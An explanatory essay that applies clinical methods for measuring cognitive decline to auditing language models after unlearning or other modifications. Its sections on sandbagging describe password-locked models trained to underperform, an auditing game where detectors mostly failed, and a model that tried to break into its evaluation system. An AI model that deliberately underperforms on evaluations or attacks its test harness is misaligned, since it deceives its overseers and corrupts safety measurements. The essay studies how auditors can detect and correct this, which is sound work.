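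The most obvious source of concern in the clinical criterion is the patient, and a language model can't fill that role. If someone asks model B whether it has become worse at chemistry, it generates a reply from its current weights, which contain no record of how the earlier version performed. Users can report a decline, as a patient's relatives do, but they may be reacting to a change in how they have to prompt the model. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that people learn how to prompt a model and have to write prompts differently when it changes. In DSM-5, concern helps to supply the patient's history, which a test against norms leaves out. For a model, a baseline supplies that history, so auditors can proceed without a complaint and use any complaints to decide what to test.

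Objective testing carries over to language models, but the norms do not. The average score would depend on which other models the auditor included, and it would change with every new release. Even among humans, norms can mislead when the test-taker does not resemble the reference group. *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools*, a British study of cognitively intact people from ethnic minorities, found that only 52.5% scored in the normal range on the MoCA, while 96.5% and 98% passed two other screening tests. A chatbot resembles the MoCA's reference group far less than these participants do.

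The loss-of-independence criterion fits language models poorly because people use the same model for different tasks. A decline in chemistry ability might make a model useless to a laboratory but go unnoticed by a travel agency. An auditor therefore has to name the user and the task before judging how much a loss matters. Once a comparison with the baseline has established a decline, the auditor could still use the criterion to measure its severity, as DSM-5 does.

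The last clause has a simple counterpart in language models. Model B might score badly because a server fault cut off its answers, or because someone raised the temperature setting. The auditor can load the saved weights, restore the original conditions and run the test again. If the score recovers, the weights were not the cause. The comparison with delirium is loose, because a delirious patient temporarily loses abilities, while a server fault does not change the model's weights. Refusals fit the clause less well, because training can cause lasting refusals without removing the underlying ability.

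### Differences between a modified model and a patient

Model B's developer knows when it modified the model, but a clinician rarely knows when a patient's dementia began. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Dementia* (Peled-Cohen and Reichart, 2025) reports that changes in the brain can begin 15 to 20 years before other people notice any symptoms. A memory test taken ten years before diagnosis may therefore already reflect the disease, whereas a test of model B run the day before its modification cannot reflect the modification.

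The old version is also still available. Suppose a user complains six months later that model B can no longer balance chemical equations, an ability nobody had thought to test. The auditor can write a new test and give it to both versions, whereas a clinician cannot go back and test the patient at 40. The developer can also put the old version back into service, which would undo the decline.

Some of the loss is intentional, and DSM-5 has no clause for this, because a patient's decline is unwelcome in every domain. An auditor must therefore decide which losses are acceptable before looking at the results. Otherwise, a developer could describe any unexpected damage as intended.

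Finally, a modification can improve one ability while it damages another. Suppose model B's test has 50 chemistry questions and 50 history questions, and the developer added history texts to the training data:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (of 50) | 42 | 30 | −12 |
| History (of 50) | 28 | 40 | +12 |
| Total (of 100) | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Model B now misses more than a quarter of the chemistry questions it used to get right, but its total score doesn't show this. DSM-5 requires decline in only one cognitive domain, and an auditor who applied the same rule would detect the loss if they scored each subject separately.

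### Models impaired to imitate patients

Some researchers damage language models on purpose, usually to study or detect human disease. Peled-Cohen and Reichart describe two early examples. In 2020, Cohen and Pakhomov fine-tuned a small language model on interviews from DementiaBank, a collection of recordings that includes people with dementia. In 2022, Li and others damaged layers of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Both projects measured the result by *perplexity*, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens that actually came next, then

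$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity falls as a model's predictions improve. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. On language typical of dementia, the altered models had lower perplexity than intact ones, and this difference helps to identify patients. Guerne (2026) reports in *Thesis proposal* that the damaged GPT-2 detected Alzheimer's disease from transcripts with 85% accuracy.

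But lower perplexity on patients' speech means the model has become better at predicting it. An actor who learns to speak like someone with dementia has not lost any memory. To show a decline, the researchers would also need to find something the model could do before and no longer can.

*Neural Erosion* (2024) comes closer because it tests one model before and after damage. The researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the model and gave it questions like those in an IQ test. For one question, the model had to find a pair of words related in the same way as "mother" and "girl". The intact model chose "father" and "boy". After a small amount of noise, it chose "man" and "boy", which loses the family relationship. With more noise, it repeated itself and stopped answering the questions. These changes meet the definition of decline used here, whether or not they resemble a disease.

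The same amount of damage can cause different degrees of decline in different models. In *Too Big to Fail*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) switched off attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, in GPT-2 models of different sizes. The larger models needed a disproportionately larger share of their heads switched off before they degraded to a similar extent. The researchers compare this to cognitive reserve, the idea that some brains withstand more disease before symptoms appear. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a modification tested on one model would have the same effect on a larger one.

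#### Whether the resemblance is real

More recent work often imitates aphasia, a loss of language that can follow a stroke, and researchers disagree about how closely the models resemble patients. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of a model that handles images and text. They compared its attempts to name 175 pictures with those of 88 people with aphasia. In six of eight response categories, the model and the patients tended to give the same kind of response to the same pictures, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. They found no significant match for similar-sounding words, such as "mat" for "cat", or for invented words unlike the right answer. They had predicted both exceptions because the model has no stage that puts speech sounds together.

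*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result with longer texts. The researchers set some of the weights in five small models to zero and checked 112,426 outputs for the symptoms of aphasia. All the symptoms appeared, but in proportions largely unlike those of patients. The two results are compatible, since a model can do poorly on the same pictures as patients and still produce a different mixture of symptoms when it writes.

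A damaged model can also closely resemble a patient because researchers searched for damage that had this effect. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) trained a program to recognise aphasic speech, then looked for attention heads whose removal made a model's answers resemble it. It found such heads in 38 of 42 settings. Some damage therefore does have patient-like effects, but an unlearning method changes weights for another purpose and may have quite different effects.

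Some imitations of impairment involve no damage to the model. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) describes a way to make a model play patients with different impairments, so that nurses and therapists can practise talking to them. The method uses steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes but doesn't change its weights. Such a model might do badly on a memory test during a role-play, but the impairment ends when the steering stops.

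Guerne's proposal includes the comparison with an earlier baseline that the BMJ study lacked. Guerne plans to deliberately impair a model in gradual stages, save a checkpoint at each stage and test every checkpoint with an adapted MoCA. The analysis would focus on how far each model falls from its own starting score, so a model that scored poorly at the outset would not count as impaired for that reason alone. Guerne had no results when the proposal appeared in March 2026.

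## Where the baseline comes from and when it can be trusted

Most patients at a memory clinic have no earlier test result, so the clinician has to estimate their previous cognitive ability from evidence the disease has not yet affected.

### Estimating a person's earlier level

Schooling and occupation are the easiest evidence to collect about a person's ability before dementia. Dementia cannot change a person's years of schooling or past work, so an estimate based on them stays the same as the illness progresses. The estimate is crude, though, because people with the same schooling differ in ability and keep learning after they leave school. Apolinario, Brucki and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating Premorbid Cognitive Abilities in Low-Educated Populations*, consider both measures useful but limited.

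Reading aloud gives a more individual estimate. In 1978, Nelson and O'Connell introduced the test now called the National Adult Reading Test (NART), a list of words whose spelling breaks the usual rules. Someone who does not know the word "pint" will rhyme it with "mint". A person who reads many rare words of this kind correctly must once have learned them, and people with large vocabularies tend to have high IQs. The method depends on this well-practised skill surviving when other abilities fail.

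Even in healthy adults the estimate is loose. The NART has a correlation of 0.69 with a full IQ test, according to Marier, Dadar and colleagues (2024), in *Irregular word reading as a marker of semantic decline in Alzheimer’s disease*. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so the typical error is

$$15\sqrt{1-0.69^2} \approx 11 \text{ points}$$

and about one healthy adult in three has an IQ more than 11 points away from the estimate.

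Patients present a further problem, because the disease may affect the reading itself. Researchers proposed two conditions in 1996 for a valid estimate. Patients should get the same estimates as similar healthy people, and the estimates should not change as the disease advances. Marier and colleagues checked an American version of the test on 2,012 people:

| Group | People | Average reading errors |
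|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 681 | 9.1 |
| Worried about memory, normal on tests | 104 | 9.8 |
| Early mild cognitive impairment | 290 | 12.0 |
| Late mild cognitive impairment | 589 | 12.9 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 348 | 16.5 |

The comparison is cross-sectional, so on its own it cannot show that anyone's reading got worse. The Alzheimer's group also had about a year less schooling than the healthy group. But within each group, people with more severe impairment read worse, and reading scores fell in several earlier studies that followed patients over time. The errors also fit a loss of word knowledge, since the age at which people usually learn a word strongly predicted whether participants read it correctly, while the word's sounds did not.

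A reading test therefore tends to set a patient's earlier level too low, which makes the loss look smaller than it is. Suppose the retired engineer had an IQ of 125 and now scores 100. If she has already forgotten some rare words, the reading test might put her earlier IQ at 115, and her 25-point decline would look like 15 points. In general, if $e_{\text{before}}$ and $e_{\text{now}}$ are the errors in the two scores, positive when a score is too high, then

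$$\text{measured decline} = \text{true decline} + e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{now}}$$

In her case $e_{\text{before}}$ is −10.

Relatives can supply evidence that does not depend on what the patient can still do. The Informant Questionnaire on Cognitive Decline in the Elderly (IQCODE) asks someone close to the patient to compare her with how she was ten years ago on everyday tasks, such as recalling recent conversations or handling money. The answers run from "much improved" to "much worse". Like the revised interview for adults with Down syndrome, the questionnaire allows for lifelong problems. It also helps when a patient is too ill to be tested fairly. *Protocol for a prospective cohort study to determine the multimodal biomarkers* (Gan, Elderton and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a study of people over 65 who come to hospital with an acute illness, many of whom will have delirium.

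Apolinario and colleagues asked relatives only about a person's earlier abilities. They studied 132 older people in Brazil who had an average of five years of schooling, for whom a reading test could reflect access to school more than ability. Their questionnaire asks whether the person could do certain things without help ten years ago, such as writing a shopping list, working out a discount or withdrawing cash from a machine, and it adds points for education and occupation. They chose ten years because dementia usually lasts less than that, although the underlying brain changes can start earlier.

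The scores were no lower in the groups with mild cognitive impairment and mild dementia than in the healthy group, as they should be if they measure the past. However, the dementia group had only 27 people, so the study could have missed a small drop. In a separate check, two relatives of each of 20 people who had just died answered independently, and their agreement was 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But two relatives can share a mistaken memory, and nobody had test results from ten years earlier to compare with their answers.

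### Baselines measured before an injury

Sports doctors can measure the baseline instead of estimating it, because they know in advance which people are likely to hit their heads. Athletes take a test before the season and again after a suspected concussion, and a score close to the baseline is one sign of recovery. The practice dates from the 1980s. Baseline testing was once considered the "cornerstone" of concussion evaluation, partly because of its intuitive appeal, according to *Using concurrent gait and cognitive assessments to identify impairments after concussion*. The American Academy of Neurology and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still recommend it, according to *The preparticipation evaluation of the young athlete*, a 2025 review.

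A baseline is only useful if the athlete took the test properly. Between 2012 and 2016, a hospital programme in the Midwestern United States tested 7,897 athletes aged 10 to 21, in groups of about 20. It used ImPACT, the most widely used test, which takes 45 minutes on a computer and measures memory, reaction time and processing speed. Researchers then applied four published checks for results too poor to reflect real ability, and 56% of the athletes failed at least one.

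Some of the baselines in that 56% may still have been usable. The checks differed widely in strictness, with ImPACT's automatic flag picking out 6% of the athletes and the broadest check picking out 48%. Younger athletes also failed more often, with 84% of ten-year-olds failing at least one check compared with 29% of 21-year-olds. Some of the younger children probably lost attention or misunderstood the instructions, but the checks also used the same cut-offs at every age. One check treated a processing-speed score below 25 as suspicious, but the average ten-year-old boy scored 23.7, so a boy who tried his hardest could easily fail it.

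Adults can also have poor baselines for innocent reasons. *Sport Concussion Assessment Tool-5th Edition (SCAT5)* studied players in Australia's top women's rugby league competition and describes five who had concussions. Several of the five had unexpectedly bad pre-season results for memory, balance or symptoms. The paper attributes such results mostly to the circumstances on the day of the test.

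#### Athletes who score low on purpose

Some athletes have a reason to do badly on the baseline test. If their baseline is low, a poor score after a concussion will look normal, and they can return to play sooner. Deliberately performing below one's ability on a test is called *sandbagging*. Parents in *Navigating uncertainty*, an interview study about concussion testing, expected young athletes to try it once they understood what the baseline was for.

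Experiments suggest that it's harder than it sounds. In a 2012 study, researchers told college athletes to do badly on ImPACT without giving them any advice, and about 11% escaped detection. Schatz and Glatts (2013), in *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT, Without Detection, Is More Difficult*, gave some participants coaching in how to fake a low score and left others to work it out for themselves. They compared three ways of catching them:

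| Check | Caught without coaching | Caught with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| ImPACT's automatic flag | 60% | 75% |
| A separate test of effort | 80% | 90% |
| ImPACT with additional indicators | 95% | 100% |

The automatic flag therefore missed 40% of the uncoached group and 25% of the coached one. The Hastings Center essay *Sports Concussions and Sandbagging*, from the same year, gives somewhat different figures for an unnamed 2013 study, with 30% missed without coaching and 35% with it. The essay's main objection, which holds with either set of figures, is that specialists may spot a faked baseline, but a coach, an athletic trainer or a family doctor assesses most high-school players.

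The additional indicators flag too many ordinary athletes to solve the problem. They are the broad check that flagged 48% of the 7,897. If 5% of those athletes were sandbagging and the check caught every one of them, only about one flagged athlete in ten would be a sandbagger. A programme that retested everyone it flagged would have to repeat nearly half its tests.

A better check would use a task that people can still do well after a concussion. *Diagnostic accuracy of tablet-based software for the detection of concussion* describes one in which people adjust two circles until they look the same size. Healthy and concussed people did about equally well, so a wildly wrong answer suggests that the person is not trying. The check also works after the injury, when someone might want a low score to support an insurance claim.

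#### When norms do as well

Baselines take time and money and are often unreliable, so doctors have long debated whether to compare an injured athlete with other athletes instead. According to an international consensus statement on concussion in sport, baseline testing is useful, but there is too little evidence to make it mandatory.

How much a baseline helps depends partly on how closely a healthy person's two scores agree. Let $r$ be the correlation between the first and second scores in a healthy group, with all spreads measured in standard deviations of a single score. A doctor who uses norms alone has to detect a loss against a spread of 1 in healthy scores. If the doctor subtracts the baseline from the second score, the healthy differences have a spread of $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, which is smaller than 1 only when $r$ is above 0.5. The doctor can also use the baseline to predict the second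 score, giving the baseline less weight when $r$ is low, which leaves a spread of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

Over one year, the reliability of ImPACT's scores ranges from 0.22 to 0.85. Treating those values as $r$ gives:

| Agreement between two tests ($r$) | Norms alone | Subtracting the baseline | Predicting from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
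| 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

For ImPACT's least stable score, simply subtracting the baseline is worse than ignoring it, and even the best use of it gains almost nothing. For the most stable score, the baseline nearly halves the spread. These figures are averages over all athletes. Someone who started far above the norm still needs a baseline, because their decline could otherwise go unnoticed, as Ruth's did.

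For some tests, researchers still need to compare baselines with norms directly. *Normative Data for Single- and Dual-Task Tandem Gait Performance in Collegiate Athletes* (Shumski, Lempke and colleagues, 2025) provides norms from 2,137 athletes for a test of walking heel-to-toe while doing a mental task such as counting down in sevens. Clinics without baselines can use these norms immediately, but the researchers leave it to future studies to determine whether norms or baselines work better. They also suggest using norms to check baselines, since a baseline time far outside the normal range may mean the athlete was not trying.

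### Choosing which version of a model to compare

A developer can rerun a model's old weights, but most models have several earlier versions, so the auditor has to decide which one represents the "previous level".

Suppose model B's developer removes its knowledge of nerve agents and promises that this will lower its score on the rest of chemistry by no more than 3 points. The developer has kept three older versions: the raw model from the first stage of training, the March public release, and an internal version from May with extra training in science. The unlearning started from the May version, and the modified model scores 75% on the rest of chemistry.

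| Version used as the baseline | Its score | Decline to 75% | Within the 3-point limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | 62% | −13 (a gain) | Yes |
| Last public release | 74% | −1 (a gain) | Yes |
| Version just before the modification | 81% | 6 | No |

All three subtractions are correct, but only the last one, which uses the pre-modification baseline, isolates the effect of unlearning. In the other two, gains from the extra science training hide the damage.

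The last public release is the right baseline for judging whether an upgrade will make a user's work harder. A laboratory that has used model B since March never had access to the 81% version, so it should compare 74% with 75%, and it will find no loss. Comparison with the raw pretrained model measures the combined effect of everything the developer did after the first stage of training. The raw model's score needs the most care, because such a model often continues a text instead of answering a question, and the score may understate its knowledge.

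Using only the version just before each modification also has a weakness. Suppose a developer makes five changes in a year and each costs 2 points. Every audit finds a loss within the 3-point limit, but by December the model has lost 10 points. An auditor can catch this by keeping one fixed older version as a second baseline. With all the versions in hand, the auditor can also divide the total change among the steps. For model B, the gain of 13 points since the raw model breaks down as

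$$75 - 62 = (74-62) + (81-74) + (75-81) = 12 + 7 - 6$$

The developer should name the baseline before anyone sees the results, since it could otherwise pick whichever version makes the modification look harmless.

Keeping the old version is risky when the modification was meant to delete something. The May version of model B still contains all its knowledge of nerve agents. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts removed data by using the outputs of the old and new versions together. The attack works even if the developer retrained the new version from scratch without the data. A baseline is therefore safest in storage that is open to auditors but not to the public.

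### Auditing without the old version

An outside auditor may never get to run the old version. The developer may have withdrawn it, or may offer only a web interface that always connects to the newest one.

The simplest remedy is to record a baseline in advance, as a pre-season test does. An auditor who expects a modification can test the current version through the interface and save every answer, along with the prompts and settings. The saved answers are enough to measure a later decline, but only on the questions asked, so the first test needs to be broad. If the old version is no longer publicly available, the auditor can ask the developer to load the stored weights and run questions the auditor chose.

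Without either, some researchers look for traces that unlearning leaves behind. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell whether a model had undergone unlearning, using either the raw scores it gave to possible next tokens or only the text it wrote. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time even when the prompts were unrelated to the removed material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

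An auditor could use such a classifier to check whether a developer had changed a model without announcing it. A positive result would not show how well the model performed before, or whether it lost anything beyond the intended material. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) warns that an attacker may be able to infer what a developer removed even when nobody can retrieve the knowledge itself. An auditor could use the same inference to choose which subjects to test most closely.

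#### The SVELA task

Finding out what happened to a particular piece of knowledge is much harder. Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues ran a competition on this problem at EVALITA 2026, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology (*SVELA at EVALITA 2026*, 2026). They used invented biographies of 800 film actors in four languages, with 20 facts about each actor, such as a birthplace or first role. They trained two small language models on some of the biographies, then used five unlearning methods to remove part of what the models had learned.

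The organisers gave competitors modified models without saying which method had produced each one. For each actor, competitors had to decide whether the model had *retained* the information, *forgotten* it, or *never seen* it. In a harder version of the task, they had to decide this for each fact separately. The organisers then ran the competitors' code on hidden models.

The competition used the F1 score, which combines two rates. For the label "forgotten", *precision* ($P$) is the share of actors given that label who really belong there, and *recall* ($R$) is the share of forgotten actors who receive it:

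$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The final score is the average over the three labels. Savelli and colleagues report a best result of 0.356, on the larger model with whole actors. To judge that figure, one needs to know what guessing would earn. In the dataset, 64% of the material is retained, 16% forgotten and 20% never seen, which gives these approximate scores:

| Method | Retained | Forgotten | Never seen | Average |
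|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Guess in proportion to the three shares | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Guess each label equally often | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Always answer "retained" | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |

The best entry was only slightly better than informed guessing. On forgotten actors, it scored below someone who picked labels with a three-sided die.

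Savelli and colleagues explain that a model's answers about deleted facts often resemble its answers about facts it never saw. Unlearning is supposed to achieve this, and if a method worked perfectly, no test could separate the two groups, so a low score could be a sign of successful unlearning. But this cannot explain the weak results for retained actors, who should have stood out. Savelli and colleagues call retained information comparatively easy to identify, yet a detector that always answered "retained" would score higher on that label than the best entry did. Probably either the detectors were weak or the models had not learned the biographies well.

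One unlearning method left somewhat clearer signs of the removal than the others. It trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know the answer to this question", which a model may not give about an actor it has never encountered. A developer who wanted to hide the removal could avoid that method.

The competition was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because competitors could train their classifiers on labelled examples of all three kinds. One entry, described in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, by Berta and Cerquitelli, needs the raw scores for possible next tokens, which many public interfaces don't provide. Berta and Cerquitelli note that evaluators in realistic situations rarely have the training data, the unlearning procedure or a retrained reference. So for now, an auditor who has only the modified model may be able to show that someone changed it, but has little chance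 of showing what it lost.

### Sandbagging by models

A model's score can also fall short of its ability. A developer could train a model to hide a dangerous skill from safety testers, and a future model might hide one to avoid restrictions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) write in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model can also underperform by accident, when a shallow attempt at unlearning suppresses a capability without removing it.

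The effect on a measured decline depends on which of the two tests the model underperforms on. Suppose a model that can answer 80% of a set of questions goes through a modification:

| Case | True score before | Measured before | True score after | Measured after | True decline | Measured decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full performance on both tests | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 20 | 20 |
| Underperforms at baseline | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20 | 0 |
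| Underperforms afterwards | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 0 | 20 |

A baseline score lower than the model's true ability hides a real loss, as when an athlete who wants to keep playing does badly on the baseline test. An auditor who relied on that score would miss damage to the model's knowledge of general chemistry. If the model instead scores below its ability on the later test, it seems to have lost knowledge it still has, much like a person who does badly on a test to support an insurance claim. On questions about nerve agents, such a score would make the developer appear to have removed dangerous knowledge when the model still has it.

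#### Trying to catch it

Taylor and colleagues, mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how well auditors can detect sandbagging. A red team of researchers prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each of the two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, which proved that it still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

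The harmless models also had to score within 5 points of the models the red team had made them from. Taylor and colleagues needed this rule because they know of no reliable way to verify that a model has genuinely lost an ability. A bigger drop could have meant that the model had learned to underperform under conditions nobody had found.

A second team, the blue team, had 160 working hours to identify the sandbaggers. It read the models' answers, examined their internal activity and tried different prompts. It could also compare the models with a weaker one it knew to be harmless. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to copy the outputs of a real, weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest ones. Classifiers meant to detect signs of deception inside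 the model flagged one sandbagger, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered them.

In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored both sandbaggers to full performance, and the team found the one it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team's final score was still two out of five.

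For an audit of decline, restoring performance matters more than detecting sandbagging. If training on one worked example raises the old version's score from 60% to 80%, the auditor knows that 60% was too low a baseline, whatever the reason. Both versions need the same treatment, or the training itself could create a difference between them. Detection is still useful for other purposes, and the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that a sandbagging model might be deceptive in other ways.

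The remedy has limits. Outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model, and correct examples are hard to write for open-ended tasks. Training worked less well when the examples came from a different test, because a model could underperform on one test and not another. Password-locked models may also be easier to restore than a model that underperforms without having been trained to.

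It is less clear whether any model does that without instructions. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that models could sandbag when told to, but that researchers had not yet detected them doing so spontaneously during evaluations. The Institute had used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models that reasoned openly about underperforming, and found none. The search could not rule out a model that underperformed without writing down its reasons.

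#### Baselines that are too high

A baseline can overstate a model's capability if the model cheats. In 2026, the AI Security Institute described a cybersecurity test that its staff had accidentally made unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the system that ran the evaluation. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

Suppose model B had found the answers to 15 of its 100 chemistry questions this way before its modification, and solved 65 honestly. Its baseline would be 80%. If the developer then fixed the security hole and the modified model again solved 65, the auditor would report a 15-point decline in chemistry, although the model's knowledge of chemistry had not changed. The auditor could not detect this mistake from the two scores alone, and so also has to examine how each version reached its answers.

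## Telling real change from measurement noise

A model's score can fall by two points after a harmless modification, because some answers vary from run to run and the score depends on which questions were chosen. People's test scores also vary between sittings, and clinicians have rules for deciding when a drop is too large to attribute to chance.

### Reliable change in a person

A *reliable change* is a change larger than repeated testing would produce if nothing real had changed. The classic measure is the reliable change index, which the psychologists Jacobson and Truax devised. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be a person's first and second scores, SD the standard deviation of scores in a reference group, and $r$ the correlation between scores when the same people take the test twice:

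$$\text{RCI} = \frac{X_2 - X_1}{SD\,\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

The denominator is the typical size of a score change in people whose ability has not changed. A share $r$ of the variance in scores reflects lasting differences between people, and the rest comes from chance, such as a bad night's sleep or a lucky guess. The chance part of a single score therefore has a standard deviation of $SD\sqrt{1-r}$. A change involves two scores, each with its own chance error, which multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{2}$.

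If the errors follow a bell curve, 5% of unchanged people get an index beyond ±1.96, half of them through a drop. Suppose the retired engineer's memory score falls from 60 to 50 on a test with an SD of 10 and an $r$ of 0.8. The typical chance change is 6.3 points, so her index is −1.58, and her clinician cannot rule out chance. If $r$ were 0.9, the typical chance change would be 4.5 points and the same drop would give an index of −2.24, which would count as a reliable decline.

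Short screening tests can detect only fairly large changes. For the 30-point Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), *Streamlining eligibility assessment for Alzheimer's disease-modifying therapies* cites published thresholds of about 4 points for two tests within 90 days. A patient could have a real decline of 3 points and still fall short of the threshold.

### Practice effects

The basic index assumes that healthy people score the same on average both times, but they often do better the second time. This gain, called a *practice effect*, may occur because they remember some of the words on a list or know what the examiner wants. Using a different but equally hard word list for the second test can reduce the effect, according to *Neuropsychological Tests in Post-operative Cognitive Dysfunction*, a review by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) of tests used around surgery.

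The benefit of practice can last for years. *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing* (Elman, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,608 men who took up to four rounds of tests about six years apart. A man can benefit from practice and still score lower than he did six years earlier, so comparing each man's early and late scores would not have separated practice from ageing. The researchers therefore compared the returning men with newly recruited men of the same age who had never taken the tests.

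Among men who attended every round, practice raised scores on 12 of 30 measures in the second round, 8 in the third and 7 in the fourth, by 0.14 to 0.35 SD. Practice helped most on memory and visual–spatial tests. Removing its effect raised the share of men with mild cognitive impairment in the fourth round from 16.3% to 21%. The researchers had also allowed for each man's score on a military test at about age 20, so lifelong low ability is unlikely to explain the extra cases.

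Subtracting an average practice effect assumes everyone benefits equally from practice. *Beyond retest gains* cites evidence that people who improve less on a second test tend to have poorer cognition and more decline later. A patient whose score stays level when healthy people gain two points may therefore already have declined.

### Studies before and after surgery

Some patients have trouble with memory or attention for weeks or months after an operation. Researchers call this postoperative cognitive dysfunction and, like sports doctors, they can test people beforehand. To allow for practice, many studies also test a control group twice, at the same interval, without surgery. If $\Delta$ is a patient's change, $M_\Delta$ the average change among the controls and $SD_\Delta$ the standard deviation of their changes, then

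$$z = \frac{\Delta - M_\Delta}{SD_\Delta}$$

and a $z$ of −1.96 or lower counts as a decline. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Short-Term Postoperative Cognitive Dysfunction and Inflammatory Response in Patients Undergoing Cytoreductive Surgery*, used this method on 51 patients having major cancer surgery, with 20 of the patients' spouses as controls. A week after the operation, 20 patients met the researchers' definition of decline.

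Other researchers use a different denominator. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Ulinastatin May Significantly Improve Postoperative Cognitive Function of Elderly Patients*, gave the MoCA twice, about a week apart, to 30 volunteers over 65. Their average rose from 26.23 to 28.15, a practice effect of 1.92 points. The SD was 1.19 for the changes and 1.64 for the first-day scores. Zhang and colleagues divided by the first-day SD, as did *Serum proteomics study on cognitive impairment after cardiac valve replacement surgery*.

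For a patient whose MoCA score drops by one point, the two denominators give opposite verdicts:

$$\frac{-1-1.92}{1.19} = -2.45 \qquad\qquad \frac{-1-1.92}{1.64} = -1.78$$

She has declined according to the SD of changes, but not according to the first-day SD.

The SD of changes is the better choice. The doctor needs to know how much one person's score varies between tests, but the first-day SD measures how much the volunteers differ from one another. As with the concussion tests, changes vary less than single scores when $r$ is above 0.5. The volunteers' figures imply an $r$ of about 0.7, so the first-day SD is too large and makes real declines easier to miss.

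Even the better denominator leaves the result for this patient uncertain. It comes from only 30 people. Many of them must have scored close to the maximum of 30 points on the second test, which limits how much they could gain from practice. Someone who started lower might gain more. Liu and colleagues consider both the MoCA and the MMSE suitable for initial screening but not for follow-up.

Some studies have no control group to supply these figures. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Gut-brain axis disruption, intestinal barrier damage, and systemic inflammation*, tested 361 gallbladder patients before surgery and two days after. In place of $r$, they used a measure of how consistent the patients' answers were within a single sitting, which is a poor guide to how scores vary between days. They say their method accounts for practice effects, but the formula does not subtract any. They found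 decline in 24 patients, and practice effects could have hidden decline in others.

The number of people classed as declining can depend heavily on the rule used. *Methodological Challenges in Determining Longitudinal Associations Between Anticholinergic Drug Use* applied three methods to the same 102 older adults, tested twice, a year apart. The reliable change index showed a decline on at least one test in 8 people. A regression method, which predicts each person's second score and counts a decline when the actual score is well below the prediction, showed a decline in 66 people. Comparing raw scores showed a decline in 88 people.

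Vu and Smith (2022), in *An Update on Postoperative Cognitive Dysfunction Following Cardiac Surgery*, list two other rules: a drop of 1 SD and a drop of 20%. The 20% rule would require a drop of more than five points for someone who starts at 26 on the MoCA. *Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting* corrects for practice but sets the cut-off at 1.0 instead of 1.96, and about 16% of unchanged people would fall below that by chance. A researcher who picks the rule after seeing the scores can therefore choose among very different rates of decline.

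### Counting flips between two versions of a model

An auditor can see which individual questions each version of a model got right. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use this information in a test for decline, adapting a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Each of $N$ questions falls into one of four groups:

| | Earlier version right | Earlier version wrong |
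|---|---|---|
| **Modified version right** | $d$ | $c$ |
| **Modified version wrong** | $b$ | $a$ |

The earlier version's score is $(b+d)/N$ and the modified version's is $(c+d)/N$, so

$$\text{drop} = \frac{b+d}{N} - \frac{c+d}{N} = \frac{b-c}{N}$$

Questions that both versions get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in the number of correct answers. All the evidence about a decline comes from the *flips*, the questions that one version answers correctly and the other incorrectly. If the earlier version was right in $b$ flips and the later version in $c$, then $b/(b+c)$ estimates the *degradation probability*.

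If the modification did not change the model's accuracy, a flip is equally likely to go either way. The number of flips for the worse then follows the same distribution as the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. The chance of getting at least $b$ heads is

$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

A small $p$ means that chance alone would seldom produce a result this lopsided. Kübler and colleagues follow the common convention of calling a result significant when $p$ is below 0.05. The test is one-sided, so it detects only losses and is more sensitive to them.

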